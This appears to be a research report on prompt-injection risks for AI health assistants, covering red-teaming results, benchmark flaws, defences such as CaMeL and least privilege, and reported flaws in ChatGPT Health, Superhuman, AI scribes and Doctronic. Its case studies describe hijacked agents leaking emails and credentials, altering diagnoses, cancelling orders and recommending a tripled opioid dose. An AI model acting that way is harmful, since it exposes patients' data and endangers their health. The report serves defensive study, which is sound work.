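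GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a costly new item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually know little about the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. GPT-Red also had incomplete information about the vending agent, but OpenAI gave it a description and a realistic simulation to practise on. Attackers can at least partly study consumer health assistants too, since anyone can sign up for one.

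The training worked very well against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* injections, and it scores above 97% on several of OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. But in the Gray Swan test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, barely lower than the 20.8% against GPT-5.5. In PromptArmor's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a third of cases.

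A model can become nearly immune to the attacks it trained on while improving little against attacks from elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's best figure is for direct injection, while the outside benchmarks test indirect injection. GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so it may already have had some of the benefit. GPT-6 Astra's 7.6% on FrontierBreach is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.3%. That is consistent with better training of this kind, but the models differ in too many ways to tell.

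A health company could use the same method with discharge letters and food logs in place of emails and code. It would need to reward the model for using legitimate medical text as well as for resisting attacks. Otherwise the model could most easily earn reward by ignoring everything in a letter that looks like an instruction, including the cardiologist's recommendation.

### Errors in the tests themselves

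Most of these benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeed much more often here too. In Anthropic's September tests, every Claude model was vulnerable to attacks tailored to the test scenarios, which succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 coding scenarios even with a detector running. Anthropic considers that test much easier for attackers than real life, so the true risk probably lies between those results and the fixed-list figures.

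The software that runs a test can also be faulty. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one benchmark for agents that use email, files and a database, and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent. The software planted an attack only if the scenario described the location in one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, it ran the task without the attack and still counted the result.

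A separate fault was that the scoring counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. The user's task often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried the database as the user had asked would count as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs according to what the agent had actually done, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

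One open model had a published attack success rate of 62.8%. In the corrected test, it read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it, though with so few attacks the true success rate could still be several per cent. Before the correction, the benchmark had also recorded legitimate work as blocked by defences when it failed because of a missing file.

Of these faults, attacks that never reach the model make it look safer than it is, while scoring by tool name makes it look less safe. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so the results do not imply that other benchmarks have the same faults. But better-resourced testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some Claude runs labelled in earlier system cards as having extended reasoning switched off had used it.

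Even a test that runs working software needs a definition of what counts as following an attack. In INFUSE, a language model that read the full log classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, compared with 15.4% for automatic checks for specific effects, such as a changed file. The difference may include attacks that influenced the agent without producing the effects being checked, as well as attacks that the language model misclassified.

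Health data would make the scoring harder. In this report's recurring example, the user asks the assistant to message a running partner, so a test that counts every sent message as a successful attack would fail an assistant that did what the user asked. Checking the recipient's address would catch a message to a stranger but miss one that tells the running partner about the user's heart condition. To catch that, the test needs to specify which facts the running partner may know. This depends on the user, since some people have already told their running partner about their heart condition and others would be very upset if an assistant did.

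## Defences that limit what an assistant can do

Some injected text will get past training, warnings and detectors. A developer can plan for this by limiting what the assistant can do afterwards. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects some callers to lie to its staff and uses software to cap refunds, so the limit holds even when an employee believes the lie.

### Fewer tools and less data

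Under least privilege, a health assistant gets only the access its job requires, such as a read-only SMART scope, a short list of tools or a small part of the record.

Shaw tested a simple tool filter on GPT-5.6 Terra. Software classified each request and offered the model only the tools needed for that type of request. One of 43 attacks succeeded without the filter and none succeeded with it, but one successful attack is too few to measure a benefit. Shaw also had a second model review every tool call. This did not improve security, and the agent failed to make the necessary tool calls in 11.5% of harmless tasks.

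A tool filter helps more with some requests than with others. An assistant can answer "Summarise my recent visits" without sending anything, so the filter can remove every sink. The request in the running example needs both the visit notes, which are a source, and a messaging tool, which is a sink, so the filter has to keep both.

In May and June 2026, Kearns measured the effect of a least-privilege redesign on the application that writes medical reports. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data, and kept a single conversation across different users' requests. The application also held the text of each prompt on the user's side, where a logged-in user could alter it. The redesign split the work among four agents, each of which could access only the data for its own part and kept no history. A policy file listed the tools each agent could call, and software blocked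 all others. The application's server assembled the prompts.

Kearns generated 800 reports with five small commercial models and made 500 attack attempts, 300 on the original design and 200 on the redesign. Altering the prompt on the user's side worked in 59% of attempts on the original design, and the redesign removed that route. The table shows how many attacks succeeded through the two remaining routes, free-text fields and retrieved records.

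| Attacker's goal | Attempts on each design | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the diagnosis, through free-text fields | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 10 | 0 |

For the last three goals combined, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. The three remaining disclosures contained instructions or technical details but no patient records. The redesign limited what the model could do but did not make it less susceptible to injection. It stopped seven attacks that misused a tool, and in six of them the model still attempted the forbidden call and the software blocked it.

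Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the diagnosis. They needed no special access, because stating a diagnosis is part of writing the report. The most persistent ones looked like notes from a doctor or a radiology department.

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. Reports took longer to produce, and for four of the five models they cost at most 20% more. But the original design was unusually weak, so a better-built application would gain less. Kearns made all the design changes at once, was the only person to score the attacks, and grouped them by goal after seeing the results. Nobody tried adaptive attacks on the finished system.

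Kearns proposes protecting the diagnosis by having software copy the Covid-19 image classifier's result straight into the report after the language model has finished writing, so that injected text could not change it. Kearns has not tested the idea. It suits values that come from a trusted program, but a cardiologist's advice exists only as prose, so a model has to read it.

### Planning before reading

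An agent that needs both a source and a sink requires a different kind of limit. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed dividing such an agent into two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this proposal into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its operation, which comes down to four steps:

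1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order, before anyone has fetched a record.
2. The program runs. When it fetches a letter, the software stores the text in a variable that the planning model cannot see. If the task depends on what the letter says, the program passes it to the reading model, which returns an answer but cannot call tools.
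3. The software labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A summary of a letter inherits the letter's labels.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels on the inputs against a policy written in advance, and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the actions that the program allows, and the program depends only on trusted information, so nothing written in a letter can add a tool call.

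A false letter can still influence the agent in two ways. It can trigger a branch that the program already contains, such as one that sets a reminder whenever a letter mentions a follow-up appointment. It can also change the content of a value, such as the text of a message that the program was always going to send. The policy check in step 4 is meant to address this second problem, which control-flow integrity does not prevent.

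These protections assume that the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes a clinic letter into the request, the planning model reads it. The tool descriptions must also be trustworthy, the policy must be correct, and the software must track every influence on a value. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's current software can miss an influence that works through a condition. For example, a program might change a setting only if a letter contains a certain word. The setting then reveals something about the letter but may still carry a trusted label. They also found that CaMeL can leak information through the way it retries failed programs.

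### Labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL's labels come from an older field called information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records how sensitive data is, so software can keep it from people who aren't allowed to see it. An integrity label records how much to trust the data, so software can keep untrustworthy text from triggering important actions. A letter imported from another clinic is both highly sensitive and not fully trusted.

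Labels spread because, once a model reads one such letter, a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as sensitive and untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point as label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. CaMeL reduces the problem by keeping the letter away from the planning model.

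Policies also differ in strictness. One rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets a tool send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a rule that blocks an email once untrusted input and sensitive data have both reached the agent. The agent still completed a harmless email task in all five trials. The result would probably be worse with medical records, because a single imported letter is both untrusted and sensitive, so the agent could not email anyone after reading it.

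### The running partner's message under CaMeL

For the running example, CaMeL's planning model could write a program that fetches the visit notes, has the reading model summarise them and shows the summary to the user. The program would then fetch the running data, have the reading model draft the training plan, look up the running partner in the user's contacts and send the plan.

Only the reading model receives the imported letter, which contains the passage by an unknown author. The passage cannot add a second message or change the medication list, because the program sends only one message and has no step that changes the list. The program takes the address from the user's contacts, never from the notes. In case the planning model writes a careless program, a policy can enforce this by blocking any message to a recipient the user did not name. The record data cannot go to a stranger if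 outsiders cannot edit the contacts.

The diagnosis could still go to the running partner. If the reading model sees the visit notes while it drafts the plan, the passage may cause it to mention the heart condition. A policy that allows only the user to see the notes would block the message, because the plan inherits the notes' label. It would also block a harmless plan that recommends only easy runs, because the label records where the text came from, not what it reveals. The program could draft the plan from the running data alone, but then the plan would not reflect the cardiologist's advice. Otherwise, somebody has to review the draft and decide whether to send it.

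CaMeL does not keep false claims out of the summary. If the passage falsely states that hard training is safe, the reading model may repeat it, and the program then displays the result as planned. The policy allows this because the user is entitled to read their own notes.

CaMeL also works poorly when the user wants a document to determine the actions, as in "book whatever tests the letter recommends". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documents. The program could include a booking step for each of a few common tests and use the letter to select among them. A false letter could then cause the assistant to book an unnecessary test from the list, but not to do anything else.

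### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how CaMeL affects task completion on 112 industrial asset management tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four specialist agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss may be smaller for newer models, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for medical tasks.

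Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that reads about a heart scan in a letter can then fetch the scan report, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provided for it. In several of the industrial tasks, a specialist agent that could not find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and the rest of the program continued anyway. A health assistant that made the same mistake could present last year's blood test as last month's.

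### Several CaMeL agents together

CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. Text planted in the database caused the system to also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

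The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans throughout. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the planted text, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as a request from its user and planned accordingly. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. They also prove that if users can make a wide enough range of requests, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is exposed as soon as one tool returns untrusted data.

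Multi-CaMeL gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. It rejects an instruction if any part of it depends on something a tool returned. The researchers compared three setups on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL in each agent.

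Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defence. The attacks are evidently too weak to show how much a current model would gain from a defence. The researchers also ran every test without data policies, so the results cover attempts to change the plan but not to slip a diagnosis into a legitimate message.

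### Safe Url and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has given ChatGPT simpler limits on outgoing data. One of them, Safe Url, deals with web addresses. Opening a link sends the full address to the website, so if the address contains a diagnosis, whoever runs the site receives it. The user may not notice, because an assistant can load a page or an image in the background.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT opens a web address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Because the page was already public and the crawler has no access to conversations, the address is unlikely to contain one user's diagnosis. If the crawler hasn't found the address, the software directs the agent to try another site or warns the user. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because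 a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce many false alarms.

Safe Url protects only against leaks through URLs. OpenAI does not claim that Safe Url makes a page's content trustworthy, and a false statement on a page in the crawler's index can still appear in the assistant's answer.

Lockdown Mode is broader and optional. OpenAI announced it in February for organisations, including those using ChatGPT for Healthcare (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026), and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. On personal accounts, it also blocks any live access to outside services, or changes made through connected apps, that would conflict with its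 protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps stay available. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises them not to enable actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see.

These limits do not depend on a model's judgement, so an attacker cannot get around them by persuading the model. Willison (2026) welcomes them for that reason. He adds that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

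OpenAI says most people don't need the setting. The case for it is stronger for someone who has connected medical records, because these combine private data with text written by strangers. Someone who mainly asks about test results would lose little by turning it on, but someone who wants training plans sent to a friend might lose the feature they use most.

OpenAI's help page warns that some risk of data theft remains even with Lockdown Mode on, for example through enabled apps. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file could also still "cause an incorrect answer", according to the page. CaMeL and Kearns's redesign leave this second risk too.

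### Asking the user first

A confirmation prompt, if the user reads it, lets them apply knowledge that no policy contains, such as whether a running partner already knows about their heart condition.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

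The testers were not working on their own files and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. In October the company announced that this kind of check would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. The check uses a classifier, so it can misjudge an action, unlike a fixed limit.

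Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

Better approval prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, the agent is about to send a file to an auditor, who is an approved recipient, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user said not to share. The same problem arises when an agent sends an approved recipient a training plan that mentions a diagnosis the recipient shouldn't see.

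| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The software can state a consequence only if it has recorded that the file came from the raw invoices, which requires the kind of tracking that CaMeL does. When Hossain and colleagues used their tracking software to block actions directly, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to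 5.0%. Blocking seems to work better than asking for approval when a rule can determine whether an action is safe.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how 303 people responded to compromised agents in nine scenarios, including healthcare. Participants who were aware of a risk often failed to protect themselves.

Confirmation has measurable benefits when it comes at a useful moment. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests with care. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work partway through a long task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who grow less careful with each prompt, and concluded that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts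 cover the actions that matter.

### Asking a clinician

Hospital software already interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

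At one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who checked overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, so the main problem seems to have been the alerts rather than the doctors. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed dozens of warnings may also dismiss a correct one. An assistant that asked for approval before every routine action would encourage the same habit.

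Despite the overrides, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking such systems to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors. Doctors can also stay attentive to alerts that are narrow. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%) about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The acceptance rate was 96% in emergency care but 48% in family and internal medicine.

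Clinicians can review text as well as actions, and no other kind of confirmation could catch wrong advice. *For the record* reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in trials of AI-drafted replies to patients nearly always edited the drafts before sending them, so they were at least reading them. However, clinicians find omissions harder to spot than mistakes.

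A confident wrong answer can also mislead an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A clinician who starts from the assistant's summary may similarly accept its errors.

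In the running example, asking the user to confirm once before the assistant sends the message would be worth the interruption. The confirmation screen should show the recipient, the full text and the fact that the text draws on a clinic letter. The user would probably spot a stranger's address or their own diagnosis. Asking them to approve the summary would achieve little, because they have not read the letters. Their cardiologist could recognise the false statement about hard training, but a clinician does not normally see a consumer assistant's answer before the user does.

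## Deployed health assistants: documented designs and reported flaws

OpenAI changed the design of ChatGPT's health feature twice in 2026. The first version kept health data separate from the rest of ChatGPT, a much simpler form of CaMeL's secrecy labels. The later versions removed most of that separation for convenience and rely instead on permission settings and checks on individual actions. Over the same period, security companies reported flaws in an email assistant, a medical chatbot and two AI scribes, which write clinicians' notes.

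### January: a separate space for health

ChatGPT Health opened to a small group of early users in January. It had its own chats, files, connected apps and memories, which are facts that ChatGPT saves from one conversation to personalise later ones. According to OpenAI, none of this flowed back into a user's other chats. If the assistant read a malicious email or web page in an ordinary chat, the injected text could not make it reveal connected medical records, because they were not available there.

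Information could flow in the other direction, from ordinary chats into health conversations. ChatGPT could use context such as a recent move to make a health conversation more relevant. The design therefore protected the confidentiality of health data more than the integrity of the answers. A false claim that entered an ordinary chat from a web page might later have influenced a health answer. This is an inference from the design, and no reported attack used that route.

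The separate space also had its own ways to take in outside content and send data out. Users could upload files and search the web there. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page from the waitlist period, lists six third-party apps, including MyFitnessPal, Peloton and Instacart. Instacart could turn a meal plan into a grocery order. Every app was off until the user enabled it, even if the user had already connected it elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave these apps an extra security review. Once enabled, an app could receive relevant parts of the health conversation and of the user's memories to complete a request.

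None of the six apps is a messaging service, so the user in the running example would probably have had to copy the training plan into a message to their running partner. That is less convenient, but the user would have had a chance to notice their own diagnosis in the text.

### July: health data in any conversation

In July, OpenAI opened the feature to adults across the United States and let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation. Among the early users, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the separate space. OpenAI explains that health questions often come up during other tasks, such as finding a recipe that avoids an allergen. Conversations outside the space could not use the connected records, which protected the records but meant that most health questions were answered without them.

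The change connected health data to sources and sinks that had been kept separate from it. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirms that users can combine health data with other apps in one conversation, with additional safeguards for sensitive actions. An attacker could now try to obtain a medical record through an injection in an email, or to use an email tool through an injection in a clinic letter.

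In the July version, the health connection itself took in less outside text than before. It linked directly to medical records, Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health. Other fitness and food apps could supply data through Apple Health, which mostly carries measurements and short names.

By default, ChatGPT asked for permission before using connected records or Apple Health data to personalise an answer. The user could approve each request or choose to always allow access. In January, ChatGPT had used connected data automatically whenever it seemed relevant, but only inside the separate space. The July permission prompt reduced the number of conversations in which an injection could reach the records. It did not help users judge the records themselves, because it did not show them the letter that the assistant was about to read.

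### September: low-risk actions by default

That prompt did not remain the default for long. Since September, new health connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins (add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services), and OpenAI sets this to "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. The current help page no longer restricts the new default to new connections. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

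- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading anything or making a change.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads without asking but asks before making a change.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it carries out low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- **Allow all actions:** it carries out every supported action without further approval prompts.

The last level has an "Elevated risk" label. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, this marks features with risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

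OpenAI gives examples of actions that may need extra review, such as sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase or sharing health information, but it does not list low-risk actions. The order of the levels suggests that reading is low-risk, so ChatGPT can probably now read connected records without asking. Users can restore the July behaviour by choosing "Always ask".

ChatGPT can also start a health conversation itself, and may send an update when a new medical record arrives or when it detects a trend in the user's Apple Health data. In the earlier versions, an imported letter had no effect until the user asked a question that led the assistant to read it. Now its arrival may be enough, so the letter's author no longer has to guess what the patient will ask. Having to guess was one of the main obstacles to turning the medical experiments into a real attack. The help page does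 not specify which tools ChatGPT can use while it prepares an update. If none of them can send data out, the worst result is a false statement in the update.

OpenAI has also changed its training policy, which affects privacy more than injection. In July, it promised not to train its models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. It still does not train on the synced data itself, but the user's settings now determine whether it can train on those conversations, according to its current help page.

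### Agents that work between conversations

On 29 September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced dots, "always-on agents" that keep working when the user is away. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. Dots were at first available only on the more expensive plans. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that the cheaper Plus plan would include them worldwide. US users who have both features can let a dot use their health data.

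A dot can act without the user there to notice a problem, though it adds no new kind of sink. In the running example, the user would at least be looking at the conversation when the assistant drafts the message. But a dot with a standing goal, such as keeping a training plan up to date, could read the imported letter and revise the plan while the user is asleep.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list several smaller changes from the same weeks. Some plugins can now start an automated task when something changes in a connected app. If outsiders can add content to that app, they can affect when the assistant starts work as well as what it reads. In October, iCloud users became able to connect their mail and calendar, which lets the assistant read email from strangers and make changes to the calendar.

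The texting feature for dots is much more restricted. A dot can exchange texts only with its owner, so an injection cannot use the feature to message a stranger, and a stranger cannot use it to send the dot instructions. An outside company, Linq, carries the messages, so the feature still requires some trust in a third party.

### What ChatGPT can and cannot change

ChatGPT's health feature cannot edit a hospital's records or write to Apple Health, Health Connect or any other connected account, so even an injection that took complete control of the conversation would leave the hospital's chart unchanged. This restriction has the same effect as a read-only SMART scope.

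ChatGPT can edit the health profile it keeps of a user's conditions, medications and family history. The user can request a change in ordinary language, and ChatGPT displays a confirmation after saving it. The medication list in the running example would be editable in this way. If injected text caused ChatGPT to remove a drug from the list, the user's main chance to catch the change would be the confirmation, and later answers might assume that the user had stopped taking the drug.

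### The check before sharing

OpenAI mainly protects against leaks through other apps by checking that the sharing of health information matches the user's request. The check happens before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose the information. ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. A saved approval does not override these protections, and ChatGPT does not offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review.

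OpenAI does not explain how it checks whether an outgoing message matches the user's request. This requires interpretation, so a model probably makes at least part of the decision, and a model can be misled. The imported letter has little chance of influencing the checking model if that model sees only the request and the outgoing message, but if it also reads the letter, the same passage could mislead both models.

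OpenAI also runs red-team exercises focused on connected health data. Testers attack the system to find weaknesses, and OpenAI uses the findings to strengthen the sharing safeguards. Neither the launch announcement nor the help page gives the number of attacks, the success rate or an example of a failure. The exercises are therefore good evidence that OpenAI takes leaks of health data seriously, but they provide little evidence of how often the safeguards work.

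Dots have their own protections. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists rules that the user can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Safe Url and the optional Lockdown Mode restrict other ways data can leave. None of these protections addresses wrong answers, because a wrong answer involves no sharing. To guard against wrong answers, OpenAI advises users to check important details against the original source and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

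### Claude's health connections

Smithsonian Magazine reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data* that Anthropic announced a similar health function for Claude within days of OpenAI's January launch. Through HealthEx, Claude requests only the categories of record that seem relevant to a question. Claude may therefore answer a question about cholesterol without retrieving a clinic letter, which keeps much untrusted text out of the conversation.

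However, the model chooses the categories, so injected text already in the conversation could influence that choice. The text could not change a SMART scope that the server enforces. The two limits would work well together, with the scope setting the maximum and the model normally requesting less.

Claude can also open web pages, which could leak private data. Anthropic limits it to certain addresses, such as ones the user has typed or a search has returned. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a gap in that limit, which Ayush Paul demonstrated in July 2026. A malicious website obtained a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by further restricting which addresses Claude may open.

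Paul's test did not involve health records, but it is relevant to the fixed limits described in the previous section. A fixed limit protects only if it covers every route, and this one had an exception that an attacker could use. The flaw was easy to fix because Anthropic only had to change one rule.

### Four flaws in products that handle medical text

Two reports from security companies describe flaws that involve indirect injection. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* covers an email assistant, and HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) covers an AI scribe that it does not name. In two reports from Mindgard, also a security company, the person using the product typed the manipulative text. *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* covers a medical chatbot, and *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* covers a second scribe.

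| Product | Channel | Type | Result | Fix | Known harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman (email) | An incoming email | Indirect | Private emails, some of them medical, reached an outsider | Patches in December 2025 and January 2026 | None reported |
| Unnamed AI scribe | An imported medical record | Indirect | Access to the vendor's credentials and to transcripts of patient visits | Not stated | None reported |
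| Doctronic (chatbot) | The user's messages | Direct | Triple the usual opioid dose in a note for a doctor | None confirmed when Mindgard published | None; the tests involved no real patients |
| Heidi (scribe) | The user's messages | Direct | A diagnosis that the tool is supposed to refuse to give | Mindgard confirmed it on 1 March 2026 | None; the tests involved no real patients |

### An email that the user never opened

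In the Superhuman test, the user asked for a summary of recent mail. Injected text in one of the emails made the assistant send the contents of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an address that the researchers controlled. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The user did not have to open the malicious email or click on anything.

Superhuman's software already blocked connections to unapproved websites, but the data left through an approved site that outsiders could use to collect data.

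PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday evening in December 2025. By its account, Superhuman acknowledged the report the same day, switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. The researchers reported further problems in January, which Superhuman patched within a week.

PromptArmor found similar weaknesses in two related products, with very different consequences. Grammarly's document assistant appeared to read only the open document and the user's questions, so it was unlikely to have private data and a stranger's text in view at the same time. Superhuman Go read web pages and could connect to the user's mail and other services. In the test, text on a review site led it to leak financial data from an email. The difference came almost entirely from what each assistant could read at the same time, which is also what changed in ChatGPT between January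 and July.

The Superhuman case matters for health data, even though nobody had connected a medical record, because test results, appointment letters and messages from insurers often arrive by email. Extra protection for a health connection does not cover copies of the same information in an inbox.

### An imported record and a vendor's passwords

HiddenLayer says one of its researchers saw a doctor use an AI scribe during an appointment in autumn 2025. Its team found a serious flaw within two hours of looking at the product. According to the company, clinicians in several countries used the scribe to document visits by more than two million patients a week.

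The injected text would arrive in an outside document, such as a referral letter, that a clinician imports as usual. The scribe's model read the document and could be made to produce harmful output, which the vendor's other software trusted and passed to a service that creates PDF files. That service had its own security flaw and could reach the vendor's internal systems. An attacker could obtain passwords and keys for the vendor's cloud accounts and databases, details of its connections to hospital record systems, and transcripts of doctor-patient conversations from the previous two weeks.

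The damage could therefore extend far beyond the patient whose letter contained the text. A single-patient permission limits what an assistant can request from a hospital's server, but not what the vendor itself stores. The closest precedent is the 2014 flaw in HL7's stylesheet, which gave an outside document the same access as the clinician who opened it. In the scribe, the document could get the same access as the vendor's software.

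The remedies are mostly ordinary software security measures. HiddenLayer recommends isolating the document service, keeping credentials away from anything the model can influence, and checking the model's output before other software uses it. These measures would have contained the attack even if the model had fully followed the injected text.

HiddenLayer's report is also the hardest of the four to check. It does not name the vendor, so the vendor's customers cannot find out whether they were affected, and other researchers cannot repeat the test. It includes no reply from the vendor and no date for a fix. It also does not make clear whether the researchers retrieved any patient transcripts or only established that an attacker could. The technical account is plausible because each part of it is a known kind of mistake, but HiddenLayer is the only source for the scale of the exposure.

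### Doctronic and the opioid dose

Doctronic's system has handled prescription renewals in Utah since a state pilot began in December 2025. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) describes the aim as reducing delays and helping patients keep taking their medication. Mindgard tested the company's public chatbot in January. The testers used false regulatory news to get it to accept 30 milligrams every 12 hours as the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, three times the usual level for most adults. The chatbot then recommended that dose in the summary it prepares for a doctor before a video consultation.

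The recommendation was formatted as a routine clinical note. A doctor who might have refused a patient's demand for a triple dose would see the dose as the system's own suggestion. Mindgard did not request a prescription or involve a real doctor, so the test does not show how many doctors would have caught the error.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) that the company excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes, whatever a conversation or note contains. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription. In Utah, prescriptions must pass eligibility rules and protocol checks, and the state runs the tool in a separate regulatory programme that Mindgard did not test.

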